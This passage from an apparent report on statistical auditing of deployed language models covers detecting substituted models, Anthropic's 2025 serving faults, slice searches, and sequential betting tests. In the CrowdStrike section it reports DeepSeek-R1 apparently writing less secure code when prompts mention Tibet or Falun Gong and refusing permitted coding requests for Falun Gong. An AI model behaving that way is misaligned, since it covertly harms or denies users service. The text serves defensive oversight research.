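Repeating questions also improves the precision of an average score only up to a limit. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes that each question has its own probability of a correct answer, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answering every question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Six answers per question reduce it by five-ninths, whereas using the same number of responses to answer six times as many questions once each would reduce it by five-sixths. No number of repeats can reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

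Real benchmarks can leave even less room for improvement. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single scores that comes from differences between problems, on a programming benchmark. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At 0.59, repeating each problem without limit helps no more than using 1.7 times as many problems. At 0.95, it helps no more than using 5% more problems.

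Prompts with different wording can still be near-duplicates. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), each test had 100 arithmetic problems, generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When every problem came from a different template, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points across tests. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.24 points. Those 100 problems gave about as much precision as eight problems from separate templates.

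The problem does not affect every benchmark. When the same study drew 40 software tasks, five from each of eight sources, the spread was about the same as in the baseline design, so tasks from one source evidently had little in common that affected the score. An auditor can check whether a test has this problem by comparing how much flag rates vary within and between groups of related prompts.

Near-duplicates matter even more for finding a slice. Suppose a language model writes 3,000 test prompts by rewording 60 randomly chosen user questions. If all the rewordings keep to the topic of the original, the chance that at least one prompt is about hearing aids is about 6%, the same as for the 60 original questions. With 3,000 randomly chosen questions, it would be 95%.

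Repeating prompts helps once the list is long enough to include prompts from the slice and the auditor looks at each prompt separately. Suppose the auditor knows the 1% baseline, sends each random prompt five times, and rejects if the grader flags at least three of the five responses to any prompt. A prompt outside the slice meets this condition about once in 100,000 times, and a hearing-aid prompt does so 84% of the time. About 1,920 prompts, or 9,600 responses, give 80% power with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, whereas the test of the overall flag rate needed 132,000 responses.

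This is no longer an aggregate test, because one prompt can decide the result. It also works only if the grader's mistakes are independent across repeats of a prompt. If the grader wrongly flagged the same one prompt in a thousand every time, a list of 1,920 would contain about two such prompts, and the auditor would nearly always raise a false alarm. Sending the same prompts to the reference would expose these mistakes, unless the grader makes them only for the deployed model's writing style.

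### A random share of requests

Repeating a prompt works much better when a deviation affects a random share of requests, because the auditor can then choose the prompt that makes the fault easiest to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues use this freedom in IRIS, which tests a gateway by repeating one request, such as a request for eight random digits. Language models are poor at producing random strings, and each is biased in its own way. Before the audit, the researchers collect strings from the advertised model and from possible substitutes, and train a classifier on features such as the frequency of each digit and the length of runs of the same digit. During the audit, a string counts as a "tell" if the classifier scores it as sufficiently unlike the advertised model's strings.

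If a gateway diverts a share ε of requests and the substitute produces a tell with probability q, a test that rejects on the first tell needs about

ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries, where δ is the accepted probability of a miss. This is the formula that gave 4,280 prompts for the hearing-aid slice, with ε and q in place of s and p₁. With 5% of requests diverted, δ at 5% and a tell in nearly every substituted response, it gives about 60 queries.

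The measured results were close to this. For the median pair of commercial models, IRIS detected diversion of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests in roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries respectively. Detection means that a batch from a dishonest gateway looked more suspicious than a batch from an honest one 95% of the time. This criterion measures how well the method ranks gateways, but it doesn't set a cut-off or fix a false-alarm rate.

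Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that had to reach a decision after 80 queries, reporting a gateway if the p-value was below 0.01. Its power was only 0.11 when the gateway diverted 5% of requests, 0.30 at 10%, 0.67 at 20% and 0.85 at 30%. Even these figures exclude the 54 of 272 model pairs whose strings were too similar. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but was 56% for one pair.

The two versions differ so much because of the background rate of tells among honest responses. The deciding version set its threshold so that about 5% of honest responses counted as tells, which puts it in the 1/ε² case. The 1/ε case requires honest tells to be extremely rare, and the auditor has to show that they are. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an auditor with 3,000 honest responses can justify at most 50 queries at a 5% false-alarm rate, even if none of the 3,000 is a tell. By the same calculation,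 finding a random share of 0.1% would take about 3,000 queries and 180,000 honest responses without a tell. The researchers point out that statisticians already knew this division between 1/ε and 1/ε² from the theory of sparse mixtures.

Repeating one request is convenient, but a test can also use different prompts to detect a substitute model that answers a random share of requests. The outlier count in *API-TAIL* works with 200 different prompts, sent once each. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, its power was at least 0.69 when the substitute answered 10% of requests. About 20 of the 200 responses in each audit came from the substitute, and the test rejected when the number of improbable responses exceeded a threshold of five to eight, depending on the conditions.

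MMD is much less suited to this kind of deviation. When a gateway diverts a share ε of requests, the distribution of responses to every prompt moves a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute's. With any kernel that compares responses prompt by prompt, MMD is therefore ε² times its value under full substitution, or only 4% of that value at ε = 20%. This fits *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, where the Hamming test lost almost all its power at that share. However, the substitute there was an 8-bit copy of the same model, so the distance was small to begin with.

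A test may score high on the average power that Zhu and colleagues report and still be almost useless for detecting substitution rates below 5%, because those rates contribute at most 0.05 to the average.

Repeating queries helps less when successive calls are not independent. Zhang and colleagues simulated a gateway that diverted 30% of requests and often used the same model for several requests in a row. With 80 queries, IRIS's power fell from 1.00 under independent routing to 0.97 when runs averaged four requests, and to 0.77 when they averaged 16. The false-alarm rate did not rise, because an honest gateway uses only one model. An auditor can reduce the loss of power by spreading queries over many separate sessions.

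### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's responses. The first, a routing error, began to affect Sonnet 4 on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of requests affected depended heavily on where customers accessed the model.

| Where customers accessed Sonnet 4 | Share of requests misrouted | Random requests for a 95% chance of including one |
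|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | at least 749,000 |

The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might receive a reply containing Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

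The third fault came from a change to the code that selects each token. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. For some configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were running.

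Anthropic's usual checks combined benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. Anthropic gives several reasons why these missed the problem. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged response may still reach the right answer. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

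The postmortem does not report how often misrouted requests failed, so the failure rates in this example are invented. Suppose a model fails 20% of the tasks in an evaluation when requests are routed correctly and 40% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.16 percentage points, and a comparison with 80% power needs about 775,000 responses each from the healthy and faulty systems. If 16% are misrouted, about 2,040 from each are enough. An evaluation of ordinary size could therefore miss the fault for most of August. It could easily detect the fault on the worst day, but only if its requests were routed the same way as customers' requests.

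Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and says this should catch faults such as the routing error. It has also developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its serving software. These aim to increase p₁ − p₀ in the formula, which can help as much as a larger sample. If misrouting raised the failure rate by 40 percentage points instead of 20, from the same baseline, the required sample at a share of 0.8% would be about a quarter as large.

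For the second fault, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Thai script almost never belongs in an answer to an English question unrelated to Thai, so the background rate is close to zero. If the fault corrupted one response in a thousand, a check of about 3,000 responses would have a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted response. Detecting the fault with a general quality score would take far more responses, because the score counts stray Thai words together with the model's ordinary mistakes.

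For the third, the company replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which check a single piece of software against a known correct answer. He criticised the company for relying more heavily on evaluations. A sorting operation has one correct result, so a single wrong answer proves a fault, which supports his criticism. But the approximate operation failed only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so a unit test would have caught the fault only if it included one of them.

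Anthropic opened its investigation because users kept complaining. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Users send far more requests than an auditor can, and their requests cover topics that no test list includes, but their complaints are hard to interpret as a statistical sample. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and when they increased sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately connect the increase to that day's routing change.

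## How can an unknown slice be searched for without false alarms?

An auditor who does not know which topic to suspect can divide all prompts into slices and test each slice separately, so that the other prompts do not dilute a deviation in one slice. But this requires many tests, and each one can raise a false alarm.

### Testing every slice on a list

Suppose the auditor divides the traffic in the running example into 1,000 slices of equal size, one of which happens to consist of the hearing-aid prompts. The auditor draws five prompts at random from each slice, sends each prompt once, and rejects the null hypothesis for any slice with three or more flags.

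The probability of three or more flags among five responses in a conforming slice is about 0.00001, the same as for five responses to a single prompt. This is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 slices, and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the audit is about 1%. A cut-off of two flags would be too low, because each conforming slice would reach it with probability 0.00098 and the auditor would expect about one false alarm in every audit.

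In the hearing-aid slice, the rule rejects 84% of the time. The audit takes 5,000 prompts, while a test of the overall flag rate takes 132,000 and has slightly less power.

Drawing 5,000 prompts at random, instead of five from every slice, would leave about one slice in eight with two prompts or fewer, which is too few to produce three flags. To get five prompts for every slice from logged traffic, the auditor would have to sort about 15,000 prompts by topic, but would send only 5,000 of them to the model.

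The number of prompts needed per slice depends on the size of the deviation. If the grader flagged only 20% of responses about hearing aids, five prompts per slice would give a power of 6%. With 35 prompts per slice and a cut-off of five flags, the power would be 86%, but the test would need 35,000 prompts in total.

The calculation also assumes that the grader wrongly flags 1% of responses in every slice. If it wrongly flagged 5% of responses in 50 of the slices, as in the mattress example, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 1% to about 6.5%.

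### When the true slice crosses the division

The 84% power depends on one of the auditor's slices matching the true one. An auditor who sorts prompts by the kind of help requested, such as comparing prices or understanding a manual, would scatter the hearing-aid prompts over several slices and mix them with prompts on which the model follows its specification. The table shows the effect of splitting the hearing-aid prompts equally among several of the 1,000 slices.

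| Slices that share the hearing-aid prompts | Flag rate in each of them | Chance of rejecting at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 2 | 35.5% | 43% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 17% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 4% |

Power also depends on the size of the slices. With 100 broad slices and 50 prompts in each, hearing aids make up a tenth of one slice. The cut-off has to be five flags, and the power is 36%. With 10,000 narrow slices, ten consist entirely of hearing-aid prompts. Testing three prompts per slice, and rejecting only when the grader flags all three, then gives a power above 98%. But this takes 30,000 prompts and a much more detailed list of topics.

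An auditor can also divide the same traffic in several ways, such as by topic, language or kind of user. Even with five divisions of 1,000 slices each, the three-in-five rule keeps the chance of a false alarm just under 5%.

### Choosing a correction

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, however the tests are related. It works best when at least one slice deviates strongly, because it tests each slice separately against a strict cut-off.

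The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, and gains power when many slices deviate. The auditor sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/M, and rejects the null hypothesis for the first i slices. This limits the false discovery rate to 5% if the tests are independent, as they are when slices share no prompts.

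Suppose the flag rate is 30% in 50 of the 1,000 slices and 1% in the rest, with five prompts per slice as before. Bonferroni requires at least three flags in a slice and finds about eight of the 50. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, two flags are enough if at least 20 slices have two or more, which is usually the case here. The auditor then reports about 24 or 25 slices, of which about one is a false alarm.

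The procedure has no advantage when only one slice deviates, since the smallest p-value must still be at most 0.05/1,000. One false finding among 25 hardly affects a claim that the model misbehaves on some topics, but it would put a wrong topic on a published list, so the auditor should retest each slice before naming it.

A permutation test can use the largest difference over all slices as its statistic. Suppose the reference and the deployed model answer the same ten prompts in each of the 1,000 slices. For each slice, the auditor counts the prompts on which the grader flags only the deployed model and subtracts the number on which it flags only the reference. In each shuffle, the auditor randomly swaps or keeps the two models' labels on each prompt, recomputes all 1,000 differences and records the largest. A slice's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which this largest difference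 is at least as large as the slice's original difference, after adding one to both the number of such shuffles and the total number of shuffles.

If the grader flags only the deployed model on five of the hearing-aid prompts and never flags only the reference, a shuffle reproduces that difference of five with probability 1/32. The other slices almost never reach five, because the two models seldom disagree there on more than one or two prompts, so the corrected p-value is about 0.03. Under Bonferroni, the same slice would need 15 such disagreements. The power is about 93% with 20,000 responses in total, and 999 shuffles are enough.

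The permuted maximum improves so much on Bonferroni because Bonferroni corrects for 999 other tests that had almost no chance of rejecting. It also handles overlapping slices better. If the list contains the same slice under ten names, Bonferroni counts it ten times, while the maximum stays the same. The method assumes that one slice stands out and that the models rarely disagree elsewhere. If they often disagreed on a hundred other topics, chance differences there would raise the maximum and hide the hearing-aid slice.

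### Many weak deviations

Sometimes no single slice gives convincing evidence, but more slices look slightly suspicious than chance explains. Suppose the true flag rate is two standard errors too high in 30 of 1,000 slices. A Bonferroni correction requires an observed difference of about 3.9 standard errors in a slice, so it has roughly a 60% chance of rejecting for at least one. A test of the overall flag rate has about the same power.

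A better test in this case counts the slices that exceed two standard errors. About 23 would do so by chance if the model conformed, but the expected number here is 37. If the auditor rejects conformity when 32 or more slices exceed that threshold, the test has about 85% power.

Higher criticism makes this comparison at many thresholds, so the auditor does not have to guess the best one. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed the statistic in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's. With M slices and p-values sorted from p₁ to p_M, it is

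HC = max over i of √M × (i/M − pᵢ) / √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The fraction i/M is the share of slices with p-values no larger than pᵢ, and pᵢ is the share expected by chance. The denominator adjusts for how much that share normally varies. The auditor usually looks only at the smaller half of the p-values and sets the cut-off by simulation to account for trying many thresholds.

Higher criticism relies for its power on the deviation affecting a small minority of slices, but still a fair number of them. It suits a change in training that slightly increases endorsements on a few dozen topics. If only the hearing-aid slice deviates, it has no advantage over the permuted maximum. It can show that some slices deviate but can't identify them, and it needs accurate small p-values. Five prompts per slice allow only six possible p-values, so the auditor would need larger samples.

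### Searching without a list of slices

Scan statistics look for a region in which one kind of observation is unusually common. *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions* (Landa, Qu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard example, in which researchers count cases of a disease in each town. They add up the cases in many overlapping circles on a map and compare the most extreme circle with the most extreme one expected by chance. Small circles locate an outbreak precisely, but a weak excess is easier to detect in a large circle because it contains more cases.

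For text, the map can consist of embeddings of the prompts, but these have hundreds of dimensions, too many to cover the space with circles. Landa and colleagues therefore build neighbourhoods from the data. They connect similar observations in a graph and start a random walk at each one. The observations where the walk is likely to be after a few steps form a small neighbourhood, and more steps give a larger one. The test checks whether observations from one sample are more common in a neighbourhood than overall.

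The auditor must choose the neighbourhoods without looking at which model produced which response. If the labels are also independent, the method controls false alarms at any sample size. A rejection means that the first distribution is denser than the second somewhere in the neighbourhood, but not necessarily at every point.

A simpler scan shows how much this could save in the running example. Each model answers a separate random set of 30,000 prompts, and the auditor keeps only the flagged responses, about 321 from the deployed model and 300 from the reference. The auditor then groups each flagged response with the 14 others whose prompts are most similar to its own. If the deployed and reference labels were assigned at random, the chance that all 15 responses in a given group came from the deployed model would be about one in 20,000. After a Bonferroni correction for 621 groups, one such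 group is still significant at about the 3% level.

The deployed model averages 21 flags on hearing aids in such an audit, and has at least 15 in 93% of audits. The scan can therefore work with about a ninth of the 266,000 prompts per model that the overall comparison needed, and it shows the auditor which prompts to read. The scan relies on the slice forming a cluster in the chosen embedding. If a customer's account number triggered the deviation, for example, the affected prompts would cover many topics, and their flags would be scattered among the grader's mistakes.

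Regression offers another way to search without a list. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, train a program to estimate m(x), the probability that an observation at point x came from the second sample. If the two distributions are identical, m(x) equals that sample's overall share π₁ everywhere. The local statistic is

T(x) = [m(x) − π₁]²,

with estimates in place of both quantities. The researchers calculate it at a list of test points, shuffle the sample labels, retrain the program, and obtain a permutation p-value for each point. They then apply a correction for multiple tests.

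Freeman, Kim and Lee (2017), in *Local Two-Sample Testing*, used a version of this method to compare the shapes of galaxies. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the heaviest and lightest quarters of 1,787 galaxies, using seven measurements of shape. They then tested 700 other galaxies, replacing the shuffles with a large-sample formula and applying Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. They found 108 in regions where heavy galaxies were significantly more common and 169 in regions where light ones were.

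A random forest can learn which measurements matter, so an auditor could give it the topic, language, length and time of each request without deciding how to combine them. The method assumes that the difference follows a pattern the forest can learn from the available data, and Kim and colleagues show that the test's power depends closely on the regression's error. The regions to be found in the galaxy study were large, whereas a random sample of 1,787 prompts would contain about two on hearing aids. A regression that averages over neighbouring prompts would probably smooth out any difference in those two.

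Landa and colleagues also object to how the results of such a test are usually interpreted. A significant result at one point depends on observations around it, and it is unclear from the regression how far away those observations can be. Unless the distributions are known to be smooth, an auditor cannot conclude that they differ at the point itself.

### Proposing a difference, then testing it on new prompts

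An auditor can search with fewer prompts by using one set of responses to find suspicious slices and another to test them. In the running example, the auditor sends two prompts from each of the 1,000 slices and keeps every slice with at least one flag. This step keeps about 20 conforming slices by chance, and it keeps the hearing-aid slice 91% of the time. The auditor then sends ten new prompts from each of these roughly 21 slices and rejects at three or more flags. Because the second test uses only new responses, it needs a correction for about 21 tests instead of 1,000. The full procedure uses about 2,200 prompts, and its power is still about 91%.

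The first step can also be informal, since the second protects against its mistakes. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) have a language model read responses from an original model and a modified one, then describe the difference in words. Their procedure has four main steps.

1. Group related prompts into contexts, by topic or by the categories of an existing dataset, and give both models the same prompts.
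2. Show GPT-5 about 20 pairs of responses from one context and ask how the two models differ.
3. Give a second model this description and a response to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see. Without knowing its origin, the second model scores from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the first model as described.
4. Test whether the scores separate the two models, using a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% across the contexts.

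The researchers measure the separation with AUC, the probability that a random response from the first model scores higher than a random response from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation.

The researchers first tested the pipeline on differences they had created. They instructed a copy of Gemini to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a person who wants power, and ran the pipeline four times for each. In every run, at least one confirmed description identified the persona, even when the researchers left out the context about the persona's own subject. On average, 65% of the other contexts produced such a description, but only 10% did for a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid playing that part.

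Descriptions that failed to identify the persona still had an average AUC of 0.90. So a description can pass the test by mentioning something related to the real change rather than the change itself. GPT-5 also tends to combine several differences in one sentence, and the test does not check each one separately.

Pope and colleagues then examined three modified Llama models. One had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, another had ten facts edited in its weights, and the third had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The table gives the number of confirmed descriptions, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements of opinion or character, BOLD contains the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

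| Change to the model | Scored responses per description | Persona, out of 135 | BOLD, out of 50 | TruthfulQA, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reasoning | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edits had surprising side effects. One edit made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler lived when he died. Afterwards the model often mentioned Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in answers about other subjects, and described entertainers as politicians. The usual Persona test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", had shown almost no change.

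The model made to forget Harry Potter produced no confirmed differences on Persona, although its descriptions had the most scored responses. On BOLD, it more often gave vague, incomplete or wrong completions. Whether this side effect was visible therefore depended on the prompts. The number of confirmed descriptions also depended on the scoring model. For the edited facts, the average per dataset was 29.3 with the Qwen model used in the main experiments, 14.0 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5-nano.

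Testing many descriptions makes each test less sensitive, because the significance cut-off has to be stricter. A single test needs 144 scored responses to detect an AUC of 0.62 with 80% power. It needs 412 at a cut-off of 0.05/135, the strictest that Benjamini–Hochberg would apply to the Persona contexts.

The researchers warn that the method can miss narrow differences, and the running example shows why. If the auditor divides the traffic into 50 equal contexts, hearing-aid prompts make up 5% of one of them. A sample of 20 pairs from that context has a 64% chance of including at least one such prompt, but GPT-5 may miss a single odd recommendation. Even if GPT-5 describes the endorsements perfectly, the other 95% of responses look the same from both models, so the AUC is only about 0.525. Confirming a difference that small would take more than 8,000 scored responses.

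With 1,000 contexts, the difference would be obvious if the clustering put the hearing-aid prompts in a context of their own. This finer division is affordable because the pipeline costs about nine cents per description, or about $90 for 1,000, plus the cost of generating the responses.

### CrowdStrike's search for trigger words

The security company CrowdStrike searched for a real narrow deviation in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the company's researchers asked the model to write programs and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran the model's weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the results.

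The study used 50 programming tasks and 121 configurations of added details. The 121 configurations could be 12 general descriptions of a customer combined with nine political or geographical details, counting "none" as an option in each set, plus 13 named organisations. The researchers ran each task five times in every configuration, for 250 runs per configuration and 30,250 in total. A language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

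DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, and says that several details, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the spiritual movement Falun Gong, had statistically significant effects. It doesn't name the test it used or any correction for multiple comparisons.

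If all runs are independent and both rates come from 250 runs, the difference between 27.2% and 19% has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons with the baseline requires 0.0004, so the difference is not significant after correction. Even if the 19% were exactly known, the p-value would be between 0.001 and 0.002, which is still too high. If every configuration had a true rate of 19%, the highest of 120 observed rates would typically be about 25%, so 27.2% is less remarkable than it looks on its own.

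The choice of baseline also exaggerates the effect of Tibet, because the example adds both Tibet and an industrial control system to the request. The *Washington Post* had published some of CrowdStrike's results in September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems had flaws when the request named no political group or region. The newspaper described these systems as the riskiest type of request, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. If the September and November figures come from the same runs, almost half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% is due to the control system. The next table compares the figures, again treating all runs as independent.

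| Comparison | Vulnerable code | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no added details | 27.2% and 19% | 0.03 |
| Control system in Tibet, against control system alone | 27.2% and 22.8% | 0.26 |
| Control system run by Islamic State, against control system alone | 42.1% and 22.8% | 0.0003 |

For Islamic State, the calculation assumes that DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of these requests, the rate Tom's Hardware gives for the group, which leaves about 97 programs. The result then just meets the cut-off of 0.0004. But the refusals were not assigned at random, so the remaining programs may come from a different mix of tasks.

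Runs of the same task are not independent, which could weaken or strengthen the evidence. The rise from 19% to 27.2% corresponds to about 20 extra vulnerable programs. They might all have come from four tasks on which the model switched from always writing secure code to never doing so, with no change on the other tasks. A sign-flip test on the 50 tasks would then give a one-sided p-value of 1/16, far from significant. If 20 different tasks instead had one extra vulnerable program each, the p-value would be about one in a million, which would easily remain significant after the correction. CrowdStrike does not publish results by task, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

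The design would have allowed a better test of the political details. If each of the nine options appeared with the same 12 customer descriptions, the researchers could average over the descriptions and compare 3,000 runs mentioning Tibet with 3,000 naming no group or place. If a difference of 4.4 percentage points (27.2% against 22.8%) held across the descriptions and the runs were independent, the p-value would be about 0.0001, well below the cut-off of 0.006 for eight comparisons. The claim that mentioning Tibet matters in general may therefore be well supported, even though the published example is weak.

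The grader is another source of doubt. A person scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the grader identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the difference it was supposed to measure. These errors could create a false effect if a mention of Tibet in the program influenced the grader. A blind check would remove all political details from the code before grading it.

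DeepSeek-R1's refusals are much stronger evidence of a deviation. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the whole answer in its written reasoning and then refused. Because the background refusal rate was near zero, a few dozen requests would have been enough to establish this difference.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result on code quality. The researchers, who did the work in the MATS research training programme, tried several sets of tasks and grading instructions, and even told the model that it was working for a company that promoted Falun Gong, but found no convincing effect. They warn that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no background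 in security.

Their grader marked 85% of the code as vulnerable before they added any political details, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. One reader of the post suspected false alarms but agreed, after inspecting the responses, that the code was insecure. With a baseline this high, a change in the odds as large as the one from 19% to 27.2% would raise the rate only to about 90%, and 250 runs on each side would detect that increase about 40% of the time. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against the original claim.

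DeepSeek had not answered the *Washington Post*'s request for comment when Tom's Hardware reported on the study. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write insecure code on purpose, and suggests that political training may have led the model to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general. The newspaper also said it was possible that the model was trained on less good code from some regions.

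A new experiment could test whether the published difference is real without repeating the search. Detecting a difference between 19% and 27.2% in a single comparison, with 80% power at the 5% level, would take about 410 independent runs on each side. Detecting the same difference among 120 comparisons would take about 1,000 on each side. Since runs of the same task are related, the experiment should use several hundred different tasks instead of repeating the original 50. It should also include the control system without Tibet, to measure the effect of the place name alone.

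## What changes when testing is continuous or adaptive?

In the tests so far, the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and gets one result. But a provider can change a deployed model at any time, so auditors want to keep checking it. They also want to follow up suspicious answers as they arrive. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for repeated checks or for follow-up tests chosen because of earlier answers.

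### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The audit of 200 prompts had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. If the auditor repeats it every week with new prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.984⁵², or 57%.

Adding each week's responses to the earlier ones and retesting the whole sample raises the false-alarm rate less, because successive results resemble each other. A two-sided test at the 5% level still wrongly rejects a conforming model about 14% of the time after five equally spaced looks at a growing sample, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and the rate approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

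In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) compared each of three models with itself, applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 responses, up to 4,000. The test raised a false alarm in 8.3% of runs for each of two models and in none for the third. With 24 runs per model, that is four false alarms in 72 runs, which is little evidence that repeated testing inflates the false alarm rate. Both samples of responses came from the same prompts, which probably kept the rate down, since the test treats the samples as independent.

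An auditor can divide the 5% among a planned number of tests, as the Bonferroni correction does for slices, but then has to decide in advance when to stop.

### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level α, however often the auditor checks the data and whenever sampling stops. The auditor can build such a test by betting against the null hypothesis. They start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bet on each response before seeing it, at odds that prevent the wealth from growing on average if the null hypothesis is true. They reject the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%.

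Suppose the null hypothesis is that the flag rate is 1%, and the auditor bets that it is 5%. A flag multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a response without a flag multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Response | Flag? | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
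| 1 | No | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | 4.80 |
| 3 | No | 0.96 | 4.60 |
| 4 | Yes | 5 | 23.0 |

The auditor rejects after the fourth response. This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose the auditor always stops when wealth reaches 20. If a conforming model had more than a 5% chance of triggering this stop, the average final wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, but fair bets cannot raise average wealth above its starting value of 1. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality.

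A test that lets the auditor stop at any time needs more evidence to reject than a fixed test of the same size. Six flags in 200 responses are enough for the fixed test to reject, but they would leave the auditor with a wealth of only 5.2, below the 20 needed to reject. The advantage is that the auditor can stop early when the deviation is large. If the true rate is 5%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 90 responses on average.

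A bad bet reduces the test's power but does not raise its false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 2% when it should be 1%, an auditor who keeps betting that it is 5% loses about 0.8% of the wealth per response in the long run and will probably never reject the null hypothesis. The auditor may therefore adjust each bet based on earlier responses, as long as the bet is set before the next response arrives.

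Betting does not remove dilution. In the running example, even an auditor who bet from the start on the exact overall flag rate, 1.069%, would need about 127,000 random prompts on average, close to the 132,000 the fixed test needed for 80% power.

### The behavioural shift audit

In one of Richter and colleagues' scenarios, a regulator certifies a model and later uses a betting-based test to check whether the version behind the provider's interface still behaves like the certified one.

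1. Send the next prompt to both the certified and the current model.
2. Score each response from 0 to 1 for the behaviour in question, such as toxicity.
3. Apply a small neural network, trained on earlier scores to tell the two models apart, to both scores. Multiply the wealth by one plus the network's output for the certified model minus its output for the current one.
4. Reject if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise retrain the network with the new scores and continue.

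The network's outputs set the bets and stay between −½ and ½, so no single prompt can reduce the auditor's wealth to zero. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the average wealth multiplier is 1 whatever the network has learned.

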